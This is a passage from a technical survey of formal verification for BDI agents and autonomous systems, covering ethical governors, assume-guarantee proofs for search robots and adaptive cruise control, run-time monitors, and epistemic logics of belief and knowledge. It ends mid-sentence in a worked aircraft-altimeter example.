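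The agent also needs a correct ranking to compare its options correctly. The printed program for the brake failure reverses the ranking in the text, with damage to the agent's own aircraft at 4 and a collision with a manned aircraft at 1. This is probably a slip, because the program for the head-on scenario follows the text. But an agent that combined the reversed ranks with the stated comparison would drive straight at the manned aircraft, and a check that it chose the least bad option by its own ranking would still pass.

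The agent also depends on the planner to label the consequences correctly. The first paper claims that the agent behaves unethically only when no more ethical option is available. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016), in *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, state the result more carefully: the agent chooses the most ethical available plan "to the best of its beliefs". If the planner fails to identify the person beside the runway, the agent may turn right without violating the property that was proved.

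### Later work on ethical properties

In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) studied a separate "governor" that assesses a robot's options and removes the less ethical ones. In their example, a human may walk into a hole. Dennis reports that the human stays out of the hole, provided that the robot can find a safe way to reach them whenever it believes they are in danger. The researchers also used PRISM to calculate the probability of a fall. They later worked with other researchers to connect a governor to a physical robot.

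In *Formal Verification of Ethical Properties in Multiagent Systems*, Mermet uses proof instead of model checking. He starts with an ethical rule that ranks conflicting moral rules. As with Ethan, someone has to supply this ranking. He then derives a set of formal properties from the ethical rule and proves that an agent's behaviour satisfies them.

Dennis and Fisher (2024) argue in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* that, to guarantee a correct system, it is not enough to verify that the agent correctly applies the values of the people it affects. An example from Dennis's slides shows how values those people approve can go wrong. A smart home assigns a value of 10 to people's safety and −1 each to switching the lights on and making people leave the house. It follows the doctrine of double effect, which requires that an action's consequences be good on balance and that the agent intend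 no bad ones. During a fire, evacuation is clearly good on balance. But people become safe by leaving, so the home would have to intend their departure. It counts that as bad, so it does not evacuate them.

Each of the home's values looks reasonable by itself, and a proof that the home applies them correctly would succeed. Dennis therefore recommends two further kinds of check. Sanity checks test requirements that should override everything else, such as basic safety and the law. Scenario checks test whether the agent makes the expected choice in particular cases. For the smart home, checking a simple property such as "if it believes there is a fire, it tries to evacuate the house" would reveal the problem.

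### When an agent counts as trying

The properties of the lifting robot and the satellite require the intention to exist at only one moment. An agent that dropped its goal in the next cycle would still pass. To require persistence, a developer could use AJPF's "release" operator:

□(G g ⇒ (B g R (G g ∨ B g))).

Once the agent has the goal g, it must keep g until it believes it has achieved g. The formula uses G instead of I because an agent may briefly have no plan between attempts. In Gwendolen, achievement goals persist unless the program drops them, so this check mainly detects plans that drop a goal too early. Some goals in the lane-changing program are instead perform goals, which disappear as soon as a plan's steps have run, whether or not the steps worked.

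An agent can keep an intention without acting on it. A Gwendolen plan can make the agent wait until it has a certain belief, as the cruise control does when it wants to reach the speed limit but does not believe it can accelerate. If it never gets that belief, it waits forever while still intending to reach the speed limit. Adding an action to the property helps only partly, because A lift_rubble stays true until another action changes the environment. The formula □◊A lift_rubble therefore holds even for a robot that lifts rubble once and then stands still, although it seems to require repeated lifting.

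A Gwendolen agent can have several intentions at once, so it may also interrupt a plan between steps to work on another intention. The lane-changing program prevents this by locking the intention to change lane until the critical steps are finished. Checking a property that mentions only the intention would not reveal a missing lock, because the agent still intends to change lane while the plan is interrupted. The intention also does not show that the plan would achieve its goal. A robot that selected a plan for freeing a human would count as intending to free them even if the plan made it drive away.

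*Observable and Attention-Directing BDI Agents for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (Archibald, Calder and colleagues, 2021) addresses a related problem in CAN, another BDI language. Under CAN's standard rules, the agent discards an intention that cannot continue and keeps no record of whether it succeeded or failed. Archibald and colleagues labelled each task as pending, active, successful or failed. They tested this on a 44-state model of a drone that retrieves objects, with three possible flight paths and separate plans for sensor and engine faults. They proved that the drone eventually marks a task as successful if its intention runs to completion, and as failed if the intention gets stuck.

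They also estimate a task's progress by dividing the number of steps completed by the total number of steps on the current route through the program. Receiving the task and selecting a plan both count as steps, so a task whose plan has two actions counts as 50% complete once the agent has selected the plan, before it has taken either action.

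## From belief to fact by explicit assumptions

Developers turn a proof about an agent's beliefs into a claim about the world by adding premises about what the proof left out, such as the sensors, motors and messages. This is a form of assume-guarantee reasoning, in which one proves that a component behaves properly if the others meet stated assumptions, and separately shows that they meet them. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* applies a model checker to the agent's program and uses ordinary logic to combine the result with premises about the rest of the system.

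Let φ be a property that the model checker has proved of the agent, ψ an assumption about its surroundings, and ξ the claim the developers want to establish. If ξ follows from φ and ψ, then ξ is true whenever the agent's surroundings satisfy ψ.

Developers can introduce the assumption at two different points. For the satellite, the researchers included it in the formula they checked, as ψ ⇒ φ, because the agent could not satisfy φ on its own. For the search robot, the model checker proves φ without assuming ψ, and developers add ψ afterwards, on paper. Adding it afterwards keeps the automaton small and makes revision easier. Under the procedure in *Verifying autonomous systems*, developers who change the agent have to revise its model, but if they learn more about the environment, they revise only the logical statements about it. The exception is when they discover a new input, such as a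 percept nobody had listed, because the model checker then has more cases to explore.

### The search robot finds a stationary human

The derivation starts from the property, already model checked, that a robot which never believes it sees a human eventually believes it has been in every square. This property mentions only beliefs. The researchers add three premises that also mention facts:

- **Correct sensing:** at every moment, the robot believes it sees a human if and only if the two are in the same square.
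- **Correct movement:** at every moment and for every square, the robot believes it is in that square if and only if it is there.
- **A stationary human:** there is one square in which the human is at every moment.

They want to show that the robot eventually finds the human, meaning that the two are in the same square and the robot believes it sees the human. The proof starts by supposing that the robot never has this belief:

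1. Call the human's square h, and suppose the robot never believes it sees a human.
2. By the model-checked property, the robot eventually believes it is in h.
3. By correct movement, it really is in h at that moment.
4. The human is always in h, so the robot and the human are in the same square.
5. By correct sensing, the robot believes it sees a human. This contradicts the supposition in step 1.
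6. The robot therefore believes at some moment that it sees a human. By correct sensing, the human is in its square at that moment, so the robot has found the human.

Steps 5 and 6 use different halves of the sensing premise. Step 5 requires that the sensor never misses a human in the robot's square, and step 6 requires that it never raises a false alarm. After a false alarm, the robot might end its search in an empty square.

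The researchers also proved the claim automatically on a 3 × 3 grid with the Logics Workbench, an online theorem prover. They used one plain proposition for "the robot believes it is in (0,0)", another for "the robot is in (0,0)", and so on, for a total of 28 across the grid. The prover did not need a theory of belief because the premises state every connection between what the robot believes and what is true.

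### Premises that the program itself breaks

The deduction is valid, but the robot's program violates the premise of correct movement even if the motors work perfectly. The robot records its new square before it starts to drive, so it briefly believes it is somewhere it has not yet reached. After checking the last square, it deletes its recorded position while it is still there. Because the premise is false for this robot, the theorem as printed does not show that it finds anyone.

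The proof can be repaired because it does not need such a strong premise. It uses the belief about position only to get the robot into the human's square at some moment. It is enough to assume, for every square, that if the robot ever believes it is there, it is there at some moment:

◊B at(x,y) ⇒ ◊at(robot,x,y).

A robot that records its destination early can satisfy this premise, provided it eventually arrives. If its wheels jam, the premise is false and the proof rightly no longer applies.

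The premise of correct sensing is also too strict about time. The robot's interpreter reads the sensors once per reasoning cycle, so the robot comes to believe that it sees someone shortly after it arrives. A more realistic premise would allow this delay but require the belief to form before the robot leaves the square. This premise covers the interpreter as well as the sensor, because even with a perfect sensor, the interpreter could form the belief too late.

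The third premise causes trouble if the rescue succeeds. It requires the human to stay in one square for ever, but the lifting robot's job is to free the human and lift them out. Fortunately, the human only has to stay there until the robot finds them. AJPF's "release" operator expresses this as

found R at(human,h),

and the proof still works. If the robot never found the human, this premise would keep the human in h for ever, and the contradiction would follow as before.

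### If the human moves

Suppose the robot checks square (0,0) first and (2,2) last. The human starts in (2,2), waits until the robot has left (0,0), and walks there by a route that avoids the robot. The robot's sensor and motors work perfectly, and it visits all nine squares, but it never shares a square with the human. It concludes that the area is empty and leaves.

The proof fails at step 4 because the robot and the human were both in (2,2), but at different times. The premise that the human is stationary rules this out by requiring the human to be in the same square at every moment. If it only required the human to be in some square at every moment, a human who wandered around the grid would satisfy it too.

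Searching the grid repeatedly would not alone restore the guarantee, because the human could keep moving into squares that the robot has just left. The developers would need another premise about the human's behaviour, for example that the human eventually stays still long enough for one complete search. They would also need a different program, since this one searches only once.

In a simulation, the same assumption could stay hidden if the programmer simply never wrote any code to move the human.

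### Combining the proofs of two robots

The researchers joined their separate proofs about the searching and lifting robots with an assumption about communication. In simplified notation, the three statements are:

1. □(B(searcher, found) ⇒ ◊B(searcher, sent))
2. □(B(searcher, sent) ⇒ ◊B(lifter, received))
3. □(B(lifter, received) ⇒ ◊B(lifter, free))

The model checker proved the first and third. The second is the assumption that messages arrive. Take any moment when the searcher believes it has found a human. By the first statement, it believes now or later that it has sent the message. From that moment, the second statement leads to a moment when the lifter believes it has received the message, and the third leads to one when it believes the human is free. Therefore

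□(B(searcher, found) ⇒ ◊B(lifter, free)).

Each statement needs its outer □, because each step starts at a moment that the previous step could not fix in advance.

This result and the earlier theorem do not together prove that the robots rescue any stationary human. The earlier theorem ends with the searcher believing that it sees a human, whereas this one begins with the separate belief "found", which the searcher adds by running a plan. In the random verification environment, the sensor can withdraw its report before the interpreter selects that plan, so the first belief does not always lead to the second. To prove the missing step, the developers could assume that the report lasts as long as the robot and the human share a square, then check that the searcher eventually adds "found".

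The combined result also establishes only a belief. Concluding that the human is actually free requires the premises that the position in the message was right, that the message arrived intact, and that the lifter believes the human is free only if this is true. The last premise is doubtful for the lifter in this example, which assumes the human is free once it has moved some rubble. The version that waits for its sensors to report a clear area is more likely to satisfy it, but the proof then also needs the premise that the report eventually comes.

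In this example, the searcher's property does not depend on the lifter, so the reasoning is not circular. But suppose the searcher sends the position only after the lifter announces that it is ready, and the lifter announces this only after receiving a position. Each robot would satisfy the property that it eventually sends its message if the other does, yet neither would ever send anything. To combine such properties without circular reasoning, developers have to show that at least one robot can send its message without waiting for the other.

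### A safe distance between two cars

The cruise-control study combines a proof about an agent with a much more demanding physical model. *Adaptive Cruise Control* (Loos, Platzer and Nistor, 2011) models two cars on a straight lane, a leader and a follower. In each round, both cars choose an acceleration and then drive for at most ε seconds before choosing again.

The leader may choose anything from its strongest braking, −B, to its strongest acceleration, A. The follower has three options:

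- It can always brake, with a force between b and B.
- It can choose any acceleration from −B to A, but only if the distance to the leader is safe.
- If it has stopped, it can stay where it is.

Here b is the minimum braking force that every car can deliver in an emergency, and B is the maximum that any car can deliver. The two differ because it would be unrealistic to assume all cars brake equally well.

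The distance is safe if

x_f + v_f²/(2b) + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv_f) < x_l + v_l²/(2B),

where x is a car's position, v is its speed, and the subscripts f and l stand for the follower and the leader.

The formula compares where the two cars would stop in the worst case. If the leader brakes as hard as possible, it stops after v_l²/(2B). The follower may be accelerating at A when this happens and may not react for ε seconds. In that time, it covers εv_f + Aε²/2 and reaches the speed v_f + Aε. It then brakes with force b and travels another (v_f + Aε)²/(2b). Multiplying this out and adding the distance covered before braking gives the left-hand side of the formula. The distance is safe if the follower would still stop behind the leader.

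Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h), A is 2 m/s², b is 6 m/s² and B is 8 m/s². The table shows how the necessary gap changes with the follower's reaction time and braking force.

| Follower | Gap must exceed |
|---|---|
| Reacts within 1 second | 60 m |
| Reacts within 2 seconds | 104 m |
| Reacts within 1 second, but b is only 3 m/s² | 145 m |

An engineer who assumes good brakes and a one-second reaction would accept a gap of 61 metres. On a slippery road where the following car can brake at only 3 m/s², that gap is far too small, even though it applied the formula correctly to the numbers it was given.

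*Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* reproduces the formula without the term εv_f, the distance the follower covers at its current speed before it reacts. In the first row of the table, this omission would reduce the necessary gap from 60 metres to 20. A follower 21 metres behind the leader would count as safe but could crash even if it only held its speed for a second before braking. This looks like a copying error. It does not affect the proof about the agent, and model checking the agent could not have revealed it, because the proof treats "safe" as a percept and does not use the formula.

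### From two cars to a highway

Loos and colleagues prove that cars following these rules never collide, provided they start far enough apart. No rule can prevent a collision if a follower is already too close to stop. The model also assumes that a chosen acceleration takes effect instantly, so ε has to cover the time needed to sense a change, reach a decision and operate the brakes.

They then use the two-car result to support a proof for any number of cars in one lane. Next, they allow cars to enter and leave the lane, and finally they combine any number of lanes into a highway. Their proof for a lane works with any cruise controller proved safe for two cars, so an engineer can replace the controller without redoing the rest of the proof. This is also assume-guarantee reasoning, with a physical model of the cars in place of a BDI agent.

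Combining local proofs requires care even when each one is correct. In an example from the paper, two cars change lanes at the same time, one in front of a third car and the other behind it. To make room, one asks the third car to slow down and the other asks it to speed up. Each request is reasonable by itself, but the third car cannot obey both. The researchers avoid such conflicts by choosing rules for individual cars that remain safe when many cars follow them at once.

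The highway result assumes that every car follows adaptive cruise control. For a single equipped car in ordinary traffic, the two-car theorem can rule out hitting the car in front, but not being hit by a human driver who follows too closely.

### Joining the agent to the theorem

The agent's goal is to drive at the speed limit. It may accelerate on its own if it believes that the distance is safe and that the driver is using neither pedal. If the driver presses the accelerator, the agent passes the command on only if it believes the distance is safe. If it loses this belief and the driver is not braking, it brakes. The researchers tested the agent in a simple simulation of the cars' movement, which evaluated the distance formula and sent the agent the percept "safe" when the formula was true.

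They then proved

□(A accelerate ⇒ B safe),

which they describe in English as a rule that the agent always believes the gap to the next car is safe when it accelerates. The aim was to show that the agent's extra goals do not interfere with the safety rules, not to repeat the analysis of the physics.

The English sentence would not be enough to apply the collision theorem. In the model of Loos and colleagues, a moving follower must brake when the distance is not safe, rather than hold its speed. Suppose an agent stops accelerating when it loses the belief "safe" but continues at 30 m/s while the car in front stops. The agent crashes even though it never accelerates without believing that the distance is safe.

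The formula is stricter than the sentence because A refers to the last action taken, so "A accelerate" stays true until the agent takes another action. Until then, the agent must believe the distance is safe every time AJPF checks the property.

This requirement would be odd for an instantaneous action, such as sending a message, because the agent's later beliefs are irrelevant. But it is close to what is physically necessary for acceleration, because a car keeps accelerating once it has received the command. The distance therefore has to be safe when acceleration starts and again each time the car could have decided to stop accelerating. In the two-car model, it has to reconsider at least every ε seconds.

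In the verification environment, percepts can change each time the agent acts, so "safe" may disappear immediately after the car accelerates. The property still held, possibly because the agent notices the change and brakes within a single reasoning cycle, and AJPF generally checks properties only at the end of a cycle.

The formula still allows the agent to switch from accelerating to holding its speed when the distance becomes unsafe. A small extension would exclude this:

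□((A accelerate ∨ A maintain_speed) ⇒ B safe).

In the printed program, the guard on the plan for maintaining speed already requires the agent to believe the distance is safe, so the extended property may well hold. Braking is the program's only other driving command, so after the agent's first driving command, the extended property would mean that in every checked state the agent either believes the distance is safe or has most recently told the car to brake.

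The collision theorem covers every combination of choices in the two-car model, so it covers the car if the model allows every decision the car makes. If the agent believes the distance is safe and the belief is true, the model allows any acceleration within the limits. If the agent does not believe the distance is safe, it has told the car to brake, and the model always allows braking with a force of at least b. The model therefore allows what the car does in both cases, and the theorem applies.

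The argument rests on several premises:

| Premise | What happens if it is false |
|---|---|
| The agent believes "safe" only when the distance formula is true | The agent accelerates when it is too close |
| The car senses, decides and acts within ε seconds | The belief is true when it forms but out of date when the car acts |
| A command to brake produces a force of at least b | The car brakes but does not stop in time |
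| The limits A, b and B are right for both cars | The formula gives the wrong distance |
| The cars start far enough apart | A collision may be unavoidable from the start |

The first premise requires the distance to be safe whenever the agent believes it is, but not the converse. If the distance is safe and the agent doesn't believe it, the car brakes unnecessarily, which may annoy the passengers or the driver behind but doesn't break the rules of the model. A cautious sensor is therefore good enough here, whereas the search robot needed one that was right in both directions.

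The third premise could fail when the driver brakes, because the system then applies the driver's braking value instead of choosing its own. The agent's plan for braking when the distance becomes unsafe also applies only if the driver is not already braking. A driver who touches the brake lightly could therefore prevent the car from braking as hard as the model requires. The agent would still satisfy the extended property, because its last command was to brake, but the collision theorem would no longer apply. The obvious remedy is for the system to use the stronger of the driver's braking and its own.

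For the version that changes lanes, the researchers proved that the car moves right or left only if it believes that side is safe. Combining this result with the highway theorem would require a similar premise about the percepts "safe_right" and "safe_left". These percepts must account for both the car in front in the new lane and the car behind, which suddenly becomes a follower after the lane change.

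### Deadlines and vehicle platoons

AJPF cannot establish the second premise in the table, because its ◊ sets no deadline. A proof about the agent therefore has to be paired with a method that can measure time.

A timed automaton is a set of discrete states with clocks. The clocks all advance at the same rate, and a transition can reset them. Conditions can compare a clock with a fixed number, such as "leave this state within 0.2 seconds". A model checker for timed automata can then test whether a response always comes before a deadline. Timed automata are simpler than hybrid automata because only their clocks vary continuously.

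Kamali and co-authors combined agent checking with timed automata to study vehicle platooning. A platoon is a line of closely spaced vehicles that coordinate their driving automatically. To join, a vehicle must exchange messages with the platoon and move into position, so both the vehicle's decisions and their timing matter.

In such a pairing, the agent's program provides evidence about which action follows which belief, while the timed model covers delays in sensing, communication and movement. For the cruise control, AJPF could show that the agent brakes after losing the belief "safe". A timed model with limits of, say, 0.3 seconds for sensing, 0.2 for reasoning and 0.4 for the brakes could then show that the car responds within an ε of one second. The three limits are new premises, but engineers can test each one by timing it.

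The timed model also has to describe the agent's decisions, and somebody usually writes this description separately from the program. If it includes a transition the program never makes, or omits one the program does make, the two proofs concern different systems. Properties checked in AJPF can serve as evidence for individual transitions, but the developers have to make sure that these properties together cover everything the timed model relies on.

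Earlier work on lines of vehicles shows how much a safety proof can depend on a single assumption about reaction times. According to Loos and colleagues, Lygeros and Lynch proved safety for a string of vehicles in which the leader brakes as hard as it can until it stops, while all the vehicles behind it start to brake at the same moment. Loos and colleagues call this instant, synchronised reaction unrealistic, and their own model allows each car up to ε seconds to respond. They also describe Dolginova and Lynch's proof about two merging platoons, which rules out collisions at high relative speed but not those at low relative speed. A summary could report either result as "the vehicles are safe", but neither would support that claim for a real motorway.

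A longer reaction time makes the assumption easier to satisfy but reduces performance. *Efficiency Analysis of Formally Verified Adaptive Cruise Controllers*, by Loos, Witmer and colleagues, studies this trade-off for cars that receive updates by radio. A longer timeout makes an update more likely to arrive in time, but it also lowers the maximum safe acceleration. The paper combines the verified controller with a model of wireless communication to calculate how the timeout affects expected efficiency. The proof establishes which combinations of timeout and acceleration are safe, and engineers can choose among these for speed or comfort.

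### Checking assumptions while the system runs

Even well-tested assumptions may become false after deployment, for instance when the brakes wear out. Ferrando and co-authors (2018 and 2021) developed run-time monitors to detect when this happens. A monitor of this kind warned of unsafe acceleration in Dennis's motorway simulation.

A monitor checks only the run that is actually happening, so it avoids the huge number of cases that slow down model checking. However, it can only detect a violation that shows up in the events it observes, and only after enough has happened to rule out the assumption. The assumptions in this section differ widely in this respect:

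| Assumption | What the monitor needs | When it can detect a violation |
|---|---|---|
| The driver never presses both pedals at once | The pedal percepts | Immediately |
| A new distance reading arrives within ε seconds | A clock and the time of the last reading | When the time runs out |
| A message eventually arrives | The records of both robots | Never, unless there is a deadline |
| The sensor detects any human in the robot's square | Another source of information about the human | Only if the other source notices the human |
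| The car can brake with a force of at least b | Measurements taken during hard braking | Possibly only in an emergency |

No finite observation can refute an assumption that uses ◊, such as the one in the third row, so developers who want to monitor such an assumption have to replace "eventually" with a deadline. If the deadline is too short, the monitor raises false alarms, and if it is too long, the warning may come too late to help.

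The fourth row is harder because the assumption compares a belief with a fact. A monitor that receives the same sensor reports as the agent cannot detect that the sensor has missed someone. It needs an independent source, such as a second sensor, which may also have faults. For the robot's position, a monitor might compare the square in the belief base with a measurement from the wheels or a camera. With the program as printed, it would report a mismatch during every move, so it could have shown on the robot's first run that the premise of correct movement was too strict.

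For the last row, engineers can test the brakes regularly or estimate the road's grip during normal driving, rather than wait for an emergency. Such estimates provide evidence about b, but the car still does not observe b directly.

An alarm shows that a premise is false, but the system may not be in danger. If the human moves from one unchecked square to another, the search robot may still find them. But the theorem no longer implies that it will, and the developers need to have decided in advance what the robot should do. It could delete its beliefs about which squares are empty and restart the search. This would be sensible if the human moved once, but it would not guarantee success if they kept moving.

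The response to a failed assumption should not depend on that assumption. If distance readings stop arriving, the car can still slow down, because braking does not require a new reading. If the brakes are weak, an emergency stop relies on the faulty component, and the car would have done better to increase its distance earlier. The separate safety system proposed for the nuclear-inspection robot in Farrell and colleagues' report would respond without relying on the main controller.

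Developers can also arrange their proofs so that an alarm does less damage. A property that holds in the unrestricted random environment still holds when a sensor fails or the driver behaves unexpectedly, as long as the inputs stay on the original list. It therefore makes sense to prove the most important restrictions on the agent, such as never accelerating without the belief "safe", in the unrestricted environment, and to use the faster, narrower checks for requirements whose failure would be less serious.

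## Models that contain both the belief and the fact

In the proof that the search robot finds a stationary human, the researchers wrote the premises linking beliefs to facts by hand, outside the model checker. Other researchers build one model that contains both beliefs and facts, so the agent can believe something false or fail to believe something true. Such a model can show how strong the evidence from a sensor report is, which a belief base alone cannot. It also needs a definition of belief or knowledge, and the usual definitions produce different results even for one robot with one faulty sensor.

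### Stored beliefs, possible worlds and knowledge

AJPF's belief operator tests whether the program can derive a statement from what it has stored. Rao and Georgeff's logic instead defines belief through possible worlds. *A Doxastic Characterisation of Autonomous Decisive Systems* (2022) describes the standard construction, which consists of a set of worlds, the facts true in each, and a relation that links each world to those the agent considers possible there. The agent believes φ if φ is true in every world it considers possible. The actual world need not be one of them, so the belief may be false.

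According to *Verifying autonomous systems*, beliefs in the BDI approach follow the logic KD45, while desires and intentions follow the weaker logic KD. KD45 is named after its four axioms, which a stored belief does not have to satisfy.

| Axiom | What it requires of the agent | Stored beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| K: B(φ ⇒ ψ) ⇒ (Bφ ⇒ Bψ) | It believes whatever follows from its beliefs | Only if the programmer has supplied the necessary belief rules |
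| D: ¬(Bφ ∧ B¬φ) | It never believes both a statement and its negation | A program can store both "safe" and "unsafe" |
| 4: Bφ ⇒ BBφ | If it believes something, it believes that it does | AJPF cannot express beliefs about beliefs |
| 5: ¬Bφ ⇒ B¬Bφ | If it lacks a belief, it believes that it lacks it | AJPF cannot express this either |

A KD45 agent also believes every logical truth, however long the proof, which no real program can do. Consistency is hard to guarantee too. *A Doxastic Characterisation of Autonomous Decisive Systems* points out that several components may jointly determine what an autonomous system believes, and that there may be nothing to ensure that the combined belief is rational. *Framing Relevance for Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2023) therefore allows very general ways of forming beliefs.

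Knowledge adds the axiom Kφ ⇒ φ, meaning that whatever an agent knows is true. *Relating Knowledge and Coordinated Action* (Moses, 2016) defines knowledge using an interpreted system, which is a set R of possible runs together with a rule for which facts are true at each moment. At each moment, the environment has a state and every agent has a local state, which contains the information the agent can use to choose its actions. An agent cannot distinguish two moments, even in different runs, if its local state is the same in both. It knows φ if φ is true at every moment in R that it cannot distinguish from the present one.

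The definition applies even to very simple devices, such as the bedside lamp that Moses gives as an example. If the switch is off, it "knows" that the lamp is not lit. For a switch that is on to know that the lamp is lit, R must contain no run in which the bulb has burnt out or the cord has failed.

MCMAS is a model checker for interpreted systems. The user describes the environment and each agent's local states and actions, along with the rules for choosing actions and updating states. MCMAS can then check formulas that contain K. It checks this description and not the agent's program, so the user has to keep the two consistent.

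### One faulty sensor

Suppose a robot stores "clear" whenever its sensor reports a clear path ahead. The sensor usually works, but a fault can make it report a clear path when there is a wall.

| Runs in the model | What happens in this run | Stores "clear" | Way is clear | Knows the way is clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faults are possible | The sensor misses a wall | Yes | No | No |
| Faults are possible | The sensor works | Yes | Yes | No |
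| Faults never occur | The sensor works | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If the sensor misses a wall, the robot does not know that the way is clear, because the way is not clear. The robot also lacks this knowledge when the sensor works, as long as faults are possible, because a faulty sensor could have put it in the same local state. Removing the faulty runs from the model gives the robot this knowledge without any change to its program or sensor.

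Moses makes the same point about messages. Alice sends Bob a message, and he receives it one step later. Alice then knows that it has arrived if every run in the model delivers messages in one step. If some runs lose or delay messages, she does not know, even though the message did arrive. A claim that an agent "knows" something therefore depends on an assumption about which runs are possible, and someone has to justify that assumption.

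In the faulty-sensor example, what the robot believes under the possible-worlds definition depends on which worlds the modeller decides it considers possible. If it considers only worlds with a working sensor, it believes the way is clear in all three cases. If it also considers a fault possible, it does not have this belief in the first two cases. The KD45 axioms allow either choice.

### Grounding the operators in program states

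Michael Wooldridge objected to this freedom. He calls a theory of agency computationally grounded if one can interpret it in terms of a concrete computational model. For a belief operator, this means that developers should be able to work out from a program's states whether "the agent believes φ" is true. KD45 alone does not meet this demand, because it does not specify which worlds are compatible with the agent's beliefs in a given program state.

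Stored belief meets this requirement directly, since the developer can run the interpreter's own derivation routine. Knowledge in an interpreted system also meets it if the local state is the contents of the program's memory, but the developer needs the set R as well. Two people who agree about what is stored in memory can therefore still disagree about what the program knows if they use different sets R.

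A logic can also refer to agents' real plans and still be unable to represent false beliefs. *Reasoning about Agent Programs using ATL-like Logics* (Yadav and Sardina, 2012) studies what groups of BDI agents can achieve with given plans. It describes a plan as suitable if the agent believes the plan's condition, but in its model the plan applies if the condition is true in the current state. In the paper's gold-mining game, an agent at location C can pick up gold if there is gold at C. The model cannot represent an agent that wrongly believes there is gold there, because it keeps no separate record of beliefs. This simplification is reasonable for studying strategy against an opponent, but every result then assumes that agents perfectly perceive whatever their plans depend on.

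### What an agent must know before it acts

Many safety requirements allow an action only if some fact is true. In one of Moses's examples, a cash machine may pay out only to customers with enough money in their accounts. When it loses contact with the bank, it refuses to pay Alice, even though she has plenty. The requirement does not mention what the machine knows, but if the machine paid Alice without being able to check her balance, it would also pay a customer with an empty account in the same situation.

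Moses calls the general rule the Knowledge of Preconditions principle: if an agent can perform an action α only when φ is true, then it can perform α only when it knows φ. The theorem requires α to be a "conscious" action, which here means only that the agent's local state completely determines whether it performs α. The proof is short:

1. Suppose that the agent at some moment performs α without knowing φ.
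2. By the definition of knowledge, R contains a moment at which the agent has the same local state but φ is false.
3. The local state determines whether the agent performs α, so it performs α at that moment too.
4. The agent has therefore performed α while φ was false, which contradicts the requirement.

The theorem applies to a Gwendolen agent only if the local state includes more than the belief base, because two robots with the same beliefs can be at different steps of a plan, with one about to drive and the other not. If the local state also includes the intentions and the current stage of the reasoning cycle, the default selection rules determine the next action. Moses notes that the theorem as stated does not apply to asynchronous systems, in which a process may wait an unpredictable time for its turn, but says that variants do.

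Collecting more data does not always produce the necessary knowledge. In another example, an agent has to print the largest number held by any member of a network. Even after receiving every number, it does not know the maximum if it cannot rule out another member. Similarly, after marking all nine squares as empty, the search robot does not know that the area is empty if the human can move.

Moses concludes that designers must get the necessary knowledge to the agent and make sure the agent detects that it has this knowledge. The belief-based property □(A drive ⇒ B clear) concerns only the second task, because it makes driving depend on a stored belief without showing that the belief carries any information about the road.

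### If any percept can arrive at any time

The random verification environment gives the agent percepts but does not model what is true outside the agent. We could add these facts by also recording in each run whether the way is clear, and allow every sequence of percepts to occur with every sequence of facts.

Whenever the robot has received the percept "clear", there is another run with exactly the same percepts in which a wall blocks the way. The program has received the same inputs in both runs, so it has made the same choices and is in the same local state. The robot therefore does not know that the way is clear. More "clear" percepts would not help, because they can also occur in front of a wall. The same argument applies to every external fact that this environment leaves open. The robot can still know things about its own program, such as which beliefs it has stored and which commands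 it has sent.

Together with Moses's theorem, this limits what developers can prove. If "the robot drives only when the way is clear" holds in this environment, the robot must know that the way is clear whenever it drives. It never knows this, so it never drives. Changing its plans cannot avoid this result. To prove anything useful about the road, the developers have to assume that some combinations of percepts and facts never occur.

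If the way is clear whenever the robot believes "clear", in every run, then the stored belief amounts to knowledge. When the robot believes "clear", it also does so at every other moment with the same local state, so the way is clear at all of those moments. Together with □(A drive ⇒ B clear), this assumption implies that the way is clear whenever driving was the robot's last action.

### Belief as knowledge relative to an assumption

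Yoram Moses and Yoav Shoham proposed treating belief as defeasible knowledge, meaning knowledge that depends on an assumption and may fail if the assumption is false. In the simplest version of their definition, an agent believes φ relative to an assumption α if

K(α ⇒ φ).

For the faulty sensor, let α be "the sensor's latest report is correct". After a report of "clear", the robot cannot rule out a wall, but it knows that if the report is correct, the way is clear. It knows this even in the run where the sensor has missed a wall, so in that run it falsely believes, relative to α, that the way is clear.

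Since whatever the robot knows is true, K(α ⇒ clear) implies α ⇒ clear. If the assumption α is also true, the way is clear. The developers can then conclude that the way is clear, but the robot still does not know this because it cannot tell whether α is true. Their evidence for α may come from laboratory tests of the sensor, which are not part of the robot's local state.

Under this version of the definition, some beliefs are too easy to hold. If α is "the way is clear", the robot believes the way is clear relative to α without using a sensor, because it knows that "clear" implies "clear". Assumptions should therefore describe how the sensor behaves and not repeat the conclusion. A robot that knows its sensor is wrong also knows that α is false, so K(α ⇒ φ) is true for every φ and the robot would count as believing everything. Requiring that the agent does not know α to be false solves this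 second problem.

*Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems, Part II* also models belief using runs and local states, but ranks possibilities with a plausibility measure. Its agents keep every observation in their local state, so they have more information than a BDI program that deletes old sensor reports.

### A pilot with an imperfect altimeter

Air France flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. According to *Belief-Aware Cyber-Physical Systems*, the only mechanical problem was a temporary malfunction of the speed sensors. Martins, Platzer and Leite (2019), in *Dynamic Doxastic Differential Dynamic Logic for Belief-Aware Cyber-Physical Systems*, cite the crash as one of three accidents in which failures of non-critical sensors gave the pilots false beliefs. The three accidents killed 574 people in total. Martins, Platzer and Leite developed a logic, d4L, for proving that a controller is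 safe even though it acts on imperfect information.

The logic extends differential dynamic logic, which describes a system as a program that mixes decisions with continuous motion. Here is the part of the notation that their worked example uses:

| Notation | Meaning |
|---|---|
| alt | The aeroplane's true altitude |
| altₐ | The altitude as the pilot, a, perceives it |
| Bₐ(ξ) | ξ is true in every world the pilot considers possible |
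| Pₐ(ξ) | ξ is true in at least one such world |
| ?φ | Continue only if φ is true |
| x := ∗ | Give x any value |
| Lₐ(γ) | Apply γ to the pilot's beliefs and leave the real world unchanged |
| [α]φ | φ is true after every possible execution of the program α |

The operator L has to represent what the pilot fails to notice as well as what the pilot notices. Suppose the wheels either lock or jam. With Lₐ(lock ∪ jam), the pilot learns that one of these happened but not which, and so considers both possible. With Lₐ(lock) ∪ Lₐ(jam), the pilot learns which one happened.

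In the worked example, the aeroplane either climbs or descends at 1,000 feet per second, and the pilot reconsiders at least every T seconds. The altimeter may read too high by less than ε. With altitude in thousands of feet, each round has three stages:

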